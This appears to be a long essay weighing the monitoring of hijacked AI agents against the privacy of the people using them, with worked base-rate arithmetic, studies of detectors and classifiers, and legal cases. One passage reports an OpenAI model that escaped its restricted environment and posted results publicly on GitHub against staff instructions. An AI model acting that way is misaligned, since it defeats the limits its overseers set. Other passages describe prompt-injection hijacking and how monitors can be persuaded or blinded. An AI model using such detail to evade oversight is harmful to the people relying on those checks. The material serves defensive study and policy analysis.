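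Learning a general baseline for detecting hijackings is harder. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions. They then tested the detectors on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real models on test tasks. Every detector had an AUC between 47% and 52%, about as good as random guessing.

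One detector that read the full text scored 99.9% on AgentDrift itself, but it had learned patterns in how the researchers' software wrote the sessions. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones, though a real attacker would have no reason to avoid mentioning the year.

The detectors were also tested mostly on unfamiliar tools, since only 7.5% of the tool calls in AgentDojo used a tool from the training data. When Abbasi and colleagues kept the tools the same and changed only the tasks, they found no clear loss of accuracy. That suggests the firm should generate its own sessions, using its real tools with invented employees and files. It would still have to test the result on real work, because an invented accountant probably won't get interrupted, change their mind or make an unusual request at quarter end.

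### One email at three levels

Suppose that on a Tuesday afternoon the accountant's agent emails a spreadsheet to an outside address that nobody at the firm has used before. What the monitor can tell depends on how much it reads:

| What the monitor reads | What it finds | What it can conclude | What it learns about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action only | Mail tool, new outside address, ordinary permission to send mail, one 2 MB attachment | The destination is unusual, but this could be theft or a new business contact | The accountant's agent wrote to this address |
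| The action and the instruction | "Reconcile the March invoices and send the result to our new auditor" | The accountant wanted the agent to email somebody new | What the accountant is working on, and that the firm has a new auditor |
| The action, the instruction and the content | The spreadsheet contains the payroll, and hidden text in a supplier's email supplied the address | An attacker has hijacked the agent | Everyone's salary, and the supplier's correspondence |

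A monitor that sees only the action can check whether the agent had permission to send mail, whether the address belongs to a known customer and whether the attachment exceeds a size limit. To check whether the user asked for the action, it also needs the instruction. If the accountant had asked only for a reconciliation, the monitor could have caught the problem from the instruction, because nobody had asked for an email. But the accountant did ask for an email, so the monitor has to read the content to detect that the agent sent the wrong file to the wrong person.

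A record of an action often includes content. For example, a call to a mail tool contains both the recipient's address and the message, so a firm that logs tool calls in full logs every email the agent sends. To monitor only actions, the firm has to remove the message and keep the address and the message's size.

### How much accuracy monitors lose

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much access to content improves attack detection. Detectors given only the tools' names, a numerical code for each request and the length of each response had an AUC of about 64%. When given the content of the requests and responses, the same type of detector reached 92% and a simpler one reached 97.5%. Metadata revealed little because most of the attacks changed a tool's inputs or outputs without changing which tools the agent used.

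The metadata detectors had scored much higher, at 90%, when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, because they had partly learned to recognise the task instead of the attack. A similar detector at the firm might flag the accountant's agent for doing an unfamiliar job.

Abbasi and colleagues got better results from metadata, with an AUC of 84% on AgentDojo after training on other AgentDojo tasks. A detector that read everything scored 99.6%, but the attacks were easy to detect because nearly every successful one contained one of five fixed phrases. Neither study gave its metadata detectors the destination of a message, which would probably be the most useful clue to a theft at the firm.

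They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that needs no training examples. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's tool calls, including their details, but not the tools' output. Its AUC on AgentDojo was 93%, although Meta had already used AgentDojo to evaluate it. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones.

That false alarm rate would be far too high at the firm. With one session per agent per day, the monitor would raise

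10,000 × 0.038 = 380

false alarms a day, while attackers hijack only 20 agents a year. If an analyst had to read the content of every flagged session, a monitor that reads less could lead to staff reading more.

Reading more doesn't always help an overseer, though. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, before they take effect. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or what the tools returned. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the tool results so that instructions hidden in them can't reach the classifier.

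When Anthropic added the explanations and tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what users wanted. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The user's instruction therefore mainly helped avoid false alarms.

The final version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions by agents that Anthropic's employees were using. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

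This is good evidence that a monitor can judge many actions without reading the files behind them. But the system as a whole still reads those files, because a separate program scans every tool result for hidden instructions before the agent sees it. Anthropic separated this program from the monitor for security reasons, not to protect privacy.

A monitor can also improve by learning more about the agent's surroundings instead of its user. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) attributes this mainly to extra context, such as whether a code repository is public. At the firm, a list of customers' official addresses would help in a similar way without describing how the accountant works.

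### How Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own staff's agents

When AI companies use agents internally, their employees are the users. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it monitored a large majority of its staff's use of Claude Code. For more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor ran on at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. The supervisor raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered and summarised the flags, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

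Checking 10% of actions doesn't mean that the supervisor saw only 10% of the work, because each check covered the session's other actions too. If the software chose actions at random, and 20 more followed a harmful one, the chance that at least one check came at or after the harmful action would be

1 − 0.9²¹ ≈ 89%

Sampling therefore saves a lot of computing but does much less for employees' privacy.

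A small minority of employees opted out of monitoring. Some of them used Claude Code with customers' data, which needed privacy protections that the monitor couldn't yet provide. Anthropic had to treat these agents' logs as information about people as well as machines, even when its own employees were using the agents.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August, Anthropic had extended this after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. It had also added a real-time classifier to its own security tests. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Watching the agent and not its user works best in these tests, because they have no user whose privacy the monitoring could invade.

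OpenAI changed its internal monitoring after a model that can work for long periods ignored limits its users had set. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack. The model found a way out of its restricted environment and also posted them publicly on GitHub. Coding agents often post there legitimately, so a monitor would have needed to see the instruction as well as the destination to tell that anything was wrong.

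OpenAI's new monitor follows the whole session and can pause it. When it does, it alerts the user, who can inspect what happened and let the agent continue if the alarm was false. An employer could copy this by alerting the accountant first. That would settle many false alarms without involving a manager, but it wouldn't work if a thief was using the account.

Outsiders can't tell how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's after-the-fact monitoring works. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI, points out that Anthropic reports how many synthetic attacks its supervisor flags, but not how many get through the later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had flagged, which means little if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of agents' output that they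 monitor in each type of deployment. Those figures would also help employees understand how much of their own work a monitor reads.

### How they monitor customers' agents

For customers, Anthropic relies heavily on checking actions as they happen. On 14 August it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

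None of this requires an analyst to read the session, so a false alarm usually delays the customer only briefly. Whether Anthropic stores the session depends on its retention rules.

Anthropic also compared the classifier with human approval without using customers' work. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding exercise and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands and the classifier caught 89%. People might be more careful with their own files than with a test project, but the gap is very large.

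To study real use, Anthropic examined flagged sessions only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users who choose auto mode may do different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. It does show that a company can use consenting users' records to study how well its monitoring works.

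OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automatic review mode. But the session monitor described in OpenAI's July account covered its own staff's use of an internal model. For business customers, OpenAI follows behaviour across sessions mainly through Private Safety Processing, in which the customer can hold the text.

### Monitoring from the user's side

AudAgent reverses the usual arrangement by letting users monitor their own agents. It runs on the user's device and checks whether an agent handles data as its privacy policy promises:

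1. Several language models read the policy and vote on what it means. The result is a list of the types of data the agent may collect, when it may collect them, what it may use them for, who may receive them and how long anyone may keep them.
2. As the agent works, software on the device looks for sensitive data moving between the user, the agent and outside services.
3. AudAgent compares each movement with the policy and shows any violation in the user's browser.

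For Bob's profile, AudAgent would check whether the policy allows the agent to send his email address to a search service. Users can also add stricter rules. Zheng and colleagues found that many policies had no explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as US social security numbers. Many agents, including those running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, would process these numbers through outside tools, but AudAgent blocked them.

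This could also stop some hijacked agents, since it applies whether a social security number is leaking because of an attack or a badly designed tool. But AudAgent mainly checks whether privacy promises are kept, so it could miss an attacker who steals a product design without touching any personal data.

It also depends on being able to see what the agent does. Zheng and colleagues assume that the software directing the agent runs on the user's device, even if the language model runs elsewhere. An overseer on the device couldn't watch an agent that runs entirely in a company's cloud. AudAgent can record another company's promise to delete data after 30 days, but a program on the accountant's laptop can't confirm that the company has done so.

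### Monitoring more closely where the risk is higher

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, propose deciding how closely to monitor an agent by the harm it could do. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less attention than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. They also want firms to record useful details instead of every step, and the industry to agree on a log format that specifies from the start what to record, who may see it and how long to keep it.

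Srikumar and Nguyen's argument is mostly about cost. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit where Srikumar leads work on AI safety, warns that monitoring agents can cost about as much as running them. Running a cheap check on everything, then an expensive one only on whatever looks risky, can cost far less. Srikumar and Nguyen report that this approach cut the extra computing for one of Anthropic's safety systems from 23% to about 1%.

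Monitoring agents according to risk saves money but doesn't always protect privacy. An agent that handles sick leave or disciplinary cases can do serious harm, so a firm would watch it closely, but its files are also the ones employees would least like anyone to read. The firm could avoid some of this conflict by rating the risk of each action rather than each agent. Reading a sick note might need no check beyond the agent's permissions, while sending one outside the firm would need close review.

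Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 outside messages that the firm's agents send each day go to new addresses. Software could check those 1,000 against the users' instructions and clear 950 of them, then read the content of the other 50. It would read the content of only

50 / 20,000 = 0.25%

of outside messages, and would need to keep only the ones that still looked suspicious. But it would miss the stolen payroll in the example, because the accountant really had asked the agent to email a new auditor. The firm could close that gap by labelling the payroll file as sensitive and checking the content of any message that carries it. The monitor would then need to know which file the agent had attached, but would not have to read everyone else's mail.

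## What monitoring costs the people it is meant to protect

Most of the 50 messages that the firm's software reads each day will be harmless, because attacks are rare. *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this point to computer security. The base rate is the share of targets among everything a monitor checks, and people tend to forget it when they judge how likely an alarm is to be right.

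Axelsson gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time. A person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Suppose that attackers have compromised 10 of the firm's 10,000 accounts, and that the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags

10 × 0.90 = 9

compromised accounts and

9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

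harmless ones. About 92% of the 109 employees whom an analyst then investigates are innocent. In general, if p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

and this share collapses as targets get rarer:

| Compromised accounts among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flagged employees who are innocent |
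|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 99% |

A more sensitive monitor would barely help. Even if it caught all 10 compromised accounts, about 91% of the flagged employees would still be innocent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would lower that share to about 53%. For this reason, Axelsson concludes that false alarms limit intrusion detection more than missed attacks do.

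These figures describe one round of checks. If the firm repeats it every month and the errors are independent, about 11% of honest employees will get at least one false flag in a year. In practice fewer would, because the same people, such as the archivist, tend to be wrongly flagged each time.

### Software that watches schoolchildren

Many US schools already monitor all their pupils to find a few in danger. Their software scans pupils' accounts and school-issued devices day and night for signs of bullying, self-harm or suicide, and alerts staff when it finds any. About 1,500 school districts use one such product, Gaggle, according to an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press (Bryan and Lurye, 2025, *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*).

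In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle raised alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, roughly 10% of the district's enrolment. At one arts school, it raised alerts about one in four pupils, approximately. Bryan and Lurye don't say how many of these alerts were mistaken, but a later Associated Press analysis counted false alarms in another district, Lawrence in Kansas, where Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months (Fortune, 2025). School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and over 200 came from homework.

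That leaves about 400 alerts that officials thought worth attention, a much higher proportion than the firm's 9 in 109. Distress among teenagers is far more common than account theft, so a school's alerts are more likely to be right. But an alert can be worth attention without preventing anything, and Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the software measurably lowers student suicide rates. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, but EFF dismisses that figure because it rests on measures the company designed.

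Schools defend even the false alarms. A counsellor in Vancouver told the reporters that an alert gave her a chance to meet a pupil she might not otherwise have met. That's a fair point when the response is a friendly conversation, and some pupils may welcome it.

Other responses do more damage, such as the involuntary psychiatric examinations that some children in Florida have undergone. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the Associated Press that many children remember these examinations as traumatic. Even a mild response can embarrass a pupil who has to explain a private message to a teacher. The triggers can be very ordinary. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, lists cases in which school software flagged pupils for visiting pages with the text of Genesis or *Romeo and Juliet*, or with material on Martin Luther King Jr.

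The alerts also create a new collection of private documents. Reporters on the joint investigation asked for records and received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents by mistake. Newsday reports that the files had no password, so anyone with the link could read them. The software had flagged these documents because they seemed to concern a child in trouble, which makes them much more sensitive than a random sample of schoolwork.

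Pupils in Lawrence have sued their district, alleging "drag-net searches and seizures" of everyone's expression without any suspicion, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. The district replaced its monitoring software, Gaggle, with a rival product and asked the court to dismiss the case. Signegy's *Kansas School Swapped AI Surveillance Tools to Escape a Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in April 2026 that changing the software didn't resolve the dispute. The court has not yet decided whether the monitoring was lawful.

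### Guessing everyone's age

Profiling affects everyone a monitor examines, while false alarms affect the people it flags. OpenAI's age prediction is a large-scale example of profiling. ChatGPT gives teenagers extra protection from sensitive or harmful content, but teenagers can lie about their age, so OpenAI uses a model to estimate which accounts belong to people under 18.

OpenAI says the model looks at how long an account has existed, what times of day its user is usually active, how usage changes over time, and the age the user gave. Apart from the stated age, these are much the same signals that the firm's monitor would use to learn an employee's habits. To find the teenagers, the model has to examine the adults in the same way. 404 Media reports in *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* that OpenAI acknowledged this when it announced the system, calling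 it "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one.

The model has also mistaken adults for teenagers, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes some who were stuck in the teenage version. OpenAI's predictions can change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may lose it. If ChatGPT had 800 million adult users and the model wrongly classified 1% of them, eight million adults would get a teenager's restrictions.

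Correcting the mistake may require more personal data. OpenAI invites the user by email and in a prompt to verify their age, and adults who do so get the ordinary version back. According to TechRadar, the verification company Persona may check an identity document or an image of the user, and then tells OpenAI only whether the account belongs to an adult. OpenAI says the data from the check is deleted afterwards. This is a careful design, but adults have to go through it only because they behaved a little like teenagers.

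Asking every user for identification would probably produce fewer errors than predicting age, but it would take more sensitive data from far more people, so prediction may well be less intrusive. The harm from prediction also depends on how OpenAI uses the result, and the uses are growing. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it was working on stricter limits on weapons information for anyone it predicts to be under 18, even if their chats contain no sign of violent intent. The limits are meant to protect teenagers, but they would also apply to an adult crime writer wrongly predicted to be under 18.

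### What people stop asking

Monitoring can also change what people do even when it makes no mistakes. Someone who knows about it may avoid asking a harmless question because it could look bad, which researchers call a chilling effect.

People looked up some sensitive topics less after news reports in June 2013 about mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Jonathon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics. Views had been rising, but they fell by roughly a quarter after the news and didn't return to their earlier trend during the study. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government also fell after the news,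 but only by a few per cent.

The two drops, a quarter and a few per cent, differ widely, and interest in terrorism may have been fading for other reasons. Neither study could compare the same people with and without the news. Still, both found a drop in subjects that are legal to read about but might attract attention, which is where fear of surveillance would produce one.

The evidence so far suggests that people may mind being monitored even when no human reads the data, which is a problem for designers of private monitoring systems. Most people who stopped reading about terrorism had little reason to think that an analyst was watching their page views. They may have worried more about what a computer would record and how somebody might use that record later.

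Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) compared monitoring by algorithms with monitoring by people in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*. In four experiments with about 1,200 people, participants remembered being monitored, came up with ideas while being monitored, or imagined working in a monitored call centre. Those monitored by an algorithm generally felt less free than those monitored by a person, and performed worse at producing ideas. Telling people that the algorithm would help them improve, and wouldn't judge them, reduced the loss of freedom they felt.

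These algorithms evaluated people's performance, whereas the firm's monitor looks for thieves. Employees might object less to software that can't affect their pay. Some people also tell a chatbot things they would hide from a friend, because they don't expect a computer to judge them. But that trust may depend on believing that what they write will have no consequences. If the firm's monitor can send an alert to a manager, an employee who wants to ask about a diagnosis or a trade union has a reason to ask somewhere else, even if no human reads the conversation.

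### Records that reach somebody else

Monitoring can have a chilling effect only on people who know about it. Many people don't know who may eventually read what they write, and the overseer can't always know either.

In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, so OpenAI could no longer honour users' choices to delete their chats. The New York Times and other publishers wanted the conversations as evidence for their copyright lawsuit. OpenAI eventually regained the right to delete new conversations, but said it would continue to store some user data dating from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access.

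The publishers also asked to search ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion, then 20 million, nearly all from people with no connection to the case. Belanger (2026), in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, reports that in January 2026 a judge rejected OpenAI's objection that the court had given too little weight to those people's privacy. By then the publishers were also asking for millions of deleted chats.

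OpenAI had removed personal details from the 20 million conversations, but another judge found that it had removed too much. The judge called the amount "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work and remove less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). Even if an overseer promises to redact its records, a court can limit how much it removes.

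Governments ask for far fewer conversations, but the number of requests is rising. The second column below comes from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and the third from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page:

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account information without content | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

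In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, a tiny share for a service with more than 900 million users. Many of the requests may have served good purposes. The publishers' lawsuit exposed far more conversations than police requests did.

Companies can also let new people read their records without outside pressure. Cox (2026) revealed in September, in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, and sometimes whole conversations. The contractors rate and criticise the replies to help OpenAI improve the chatbot. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

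The contractors read a chatbot's replies to help fix its tendency to flatter people, which is a respectable reason but isn't safety monitoring. The effect on users is still similar, since a stranger reads something they thought was between them and a machine. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. In Europe, it can be a legal problem if users don't know. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that the company collecting the data must tell users.

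### When a warning goes nowhere

Too little monitoring, or a failure to act on what it finds, can lead to deaths. On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. Five of the dead were pupils at the local secondary school. At least 25 other people were injured.

Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account for descriptions of gun violence over several days and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone outside the company.

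OpenAI's rule at the time was to contact the police only when there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. The company told the newspaper that it weighs the danger of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. After the attack, OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to contact the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account under the new rules.

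So detection worked for this account. The software found it, people read it, and some of them understood it correctly. The failure was in the decision that followed and the threshold used to make it. Collecting more data on ChatGPT's other users would not have changed either.

However, the attacker also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but it failed to link this account to the banned one. The company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

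That supports the people who want overseers to keep and link records, but only for a fairly narrow kind of record. OpenAI could store identifying details of users it has banned for violence without keeping a history of everyone's behaviour. But it has to check every new user against the list, so everybody has to supply details that are hard to fake.

Nobody can say whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The local police already knew the attacker. They had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. But the police hadn't seen the conversations, and OpenAI, as far as anyone has reported, didn't know about the visits or the guns. Either piece of information might have made the other look more urgent. A report would have given the police both, without giving OpenAI access to anyone's police record.

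It's also easier to recognise the right account afterwards. People write about violence in novels, history essays and angry messages they don't mean, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 900 million users is planning serious violence, and that software flags 90% of these people and only 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag 810 people who are planning violence and about 90,000 who aren't. The next step depends on how cautious the human reviewers are:

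| Reviewers' approach | People planning violence whom they report | Harmless people whom they report |
|---|---|---|
| Report 90% of real cases and 1% of harmless ones | 729 | 900 |
| Report 95% of real cases and 5% of harmless ones | 770 | 4,500 |

The second approach finds about 40 more dangerous people but also sends the police to 3,600 more harmless ones. After an attack that killed eight people, many would accept that trade-off. They might change their minds if the visits often ended in an arrest or an involuntary psychiatric examination, or if officers arrived expecting a gunman.

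OpenAI is now under pressure to report more. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). British Columbia's government, survivors and witnesses are suing Altman and the company, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), and the province's attorney general wants changes to criminal law that would make AI companies easier to hold accountable. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) uses the case to discuss a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. A company that fears being sued over a missed attack has good reason to report doubtful cases, particularly if families are unlikely to sue over needless police visits.

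OpenAI says it made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That is about one for every 4.5 million users, so the company still seems to report only a very small share of the people who write about violence. But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for judging the figure. OpenAI also did not say how many of the reports led police to a real danger.

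OpenAI is also working on responses that don't involve the police, including letting ChatGPT end a conversation when a user seems fixated on hurting someone. Ending a novelist's chat by mistake does much less harm than having armed police question them about their plot, so OpenAI could use this response on weaker evidence. Ending a conversation wouldn't have been enough in Tumbler Ridge, where the attacker lost an account and opened another.

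## How an overseer can weigh detection against profiling

European courts decide whether surveillance is justified with a test called proportionality, which builds on the idea that a more harmful measure needs a stronger reason. The test has four steps:

1. Legitimate aim: the overseer has an acceptable purpose.
2. Suitability: the measure helps to achieve that purpose.
3. Necessity: no less intrusive measure would achieve it as well.
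4. Balance: the benefit is worth the intrusion.

A measure that fails one step doesn't go on to the next. The firm with 10,000 agents aims to catch hijacked agents and stolen accounts. It has to state the aim that narrowly, because if the aim were "to protect the company", almost any record would help and the later steps would exclude very little. Suitability rules out performance reviews, since employees with bad reviews are no more likely to have had their passwords stolen. Necessity rules out personal baselines if the firm fears only bulk theft, because a department's baseline catches 99.9% of attacks as large as the accountant's 130 files.

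Only the last step requires trading security against privacy, and it applies when the more intrusive measure actually catches more attackers.

### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes much of this test a legal requirement. It covers any information about an identifiable person, even in records the firm calls "agent logs". Berrick (2025) points out in *Minding Mindful Machines* that the detailed data agents generate as they work, including logs of their actions, may count as personal data.

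The firm therefore needs a legal basis for its monitoring. This would usually be its legitimate interest in security, which it has to weigh against its employees' rights. It must also follow the principle of data minimisation, which allows it to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose.

If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, the firm has to complete an impact assessment before the monitoring starts. In it, the firm describes the monitoring, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. A firm that systematically tracks 10,000 employees would almost certainly need one.

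### Bărbulescu v. Romania

The leading European case on workplace monitoring concerns Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales at a Romanian company, who had set up a chat account at his employer's request to answer clients. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week. When he denied using the account for personal purposes, the company showed him a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée, and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights' *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017) gives these facts.

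The Romanian courts sided with the company, and so did a seven-judge chamber of the European court in 2016. The following year the court's 17-judge Grand Chamber disagreed by eleven votes to six, holding that an employer's rules can't reduce private social life at work to zero. The company had banned personal use and Bărbulescu knew it, but it hadn't told him in advance that it might read his messages.

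The European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a question-and-answer sheet on the ruling, lists six points that national courts should examine. The right-hand column applies them to the firm:

| What a court should examine | What the firm could do |
|---|---|
| Whether employees had clear notice before the monitoring began | Tell staff what the software checks and when an analyst may open messages |
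| How far the monitoring went, for how long, and how many people saw the results | Limit content review to flagged accounts, a fixed period and a few named analysts |
| Whether the employer had legitimate reasons, with stronger ones for reading content | Document the attacks it has seen and why metadata can't settle a case |
| Whether a less intrusive method would have worked | Test other methods on staged attacks first |
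| What happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for the stated aim | Use a flag to secure an account, never to assess performance |
| Whether the employee had adequate safeguards | Block access to content unless staff had notice that it could happen |

The ruling binds states, whose courts must protect employees, so it doesn't apply directly to a private firm. But an employee dismissed over a flagged message could ask a national court to work through this list.

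### Amazon's warehouse scanners

A French case shows how regulators and judges can apply the same principles differently. Workers in Amazon's French warehouses carry scanners that record each task. In December 2023, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, mainly over what the company did with those records.

According to the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), one indicator at Amazon flagged any item that a worker scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Two others recorded pauses, one for those of ten minutes or more and the other for those of one to ten minutes. The CNIL considered all three illegal, partly because workers might have to justify every interruption. It also objected that Amazon kept all the data and indicators on every worker for 31 days, when live data and weekly summaries would have been enough.

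On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. The judges found the three indicators lawful but the 31-day storage unlawful. The ruling appears in *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest from ACA-Europe, an association of administrative courts.

PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* gives the judges' reasons for reducing the fine. The speed indicator was used to detect handling errors and didn't force anyone to work faster. The idle-time indicator didn't count short pauses, and the judges found that the third indicator covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. But Amazon couldn't show why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days.

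An overseer may be allowed to measure something but not to store it for a month, and has to justify the storage separately. Anthropic's default retention period is only a day shorter than Amazon's, but that doesn't make it unlawful. A security investigator often needs to look back over several weeks, whereas a warehouse supervisor deciding who needs help mostly needs to know what is happening now.

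A lawful measure can also be more intrusive than necessary. KTVZ reported that Amazon had switched off the speed indicator after the CNIL's questions and would raise the threshold for idle time from 10 minutes to 30. The judges later accepted the ten-minute threshold, but it was unnecessary if the warehouses ran just as well after the change.

### The AI Act's duty to keep logs

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires some overseers to keep records. AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants, must log events automatically. Article 26, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), requires the organisations that use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months, unless another law, particularly one on data protection, provides otherwise.

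None of this is in force yet, because the EU postponed the duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruiting and managing workers. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is August 2028. The amending regulation, published on the legal database EUR-Lex, leaves the articles on logs unchanged. It also lets organisations that must assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights reuse parts of their GDPR impact assessment.

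An agent that sorts an accountant's mail probably isn't high-risk, but a monitor that profiles each employee might be, because Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour. If the firm chooses personal baselines, its monitor could come under the duty to keep logs.

The AI Act's six-month minimum conflicts less than it might seem with the view that 31 days is too long under the GDPR. The AI Act requires a record of what the AI system did, while the GDPR limits what the firm may keep about people. The firm could store an agent's actions under a pseudonym for six months, leave out the text of messages, and keep the names elsewhere. Pseudonymous records still count as personal data, so the firm would have to justify keeping each field.

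The GDPR itself may change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that disagreement had delayed a vote on a separate package of amendments.

### Reading in two stages

None of these rules sets a limit on how many people's messages the firm may open to catch one thief. To see what is at stake, suppose again that attackers have compromised 10 of the 10,000 accounts, and that reviewing an account's content reveals a compromise 90% of the time. If the firm opens everyone's content, it finds

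10 × 0.90 = 9

compromised accounts.

Alternatively, software could begin with metadata alone, and the firm could open content only for the accounts that the software flags. Suppose this first stage flags 5% of harmless accounts and 80% of compromised ones. The firm then opens the content of

9,990 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.80 ≈ 508

people and finds

10 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 7.2

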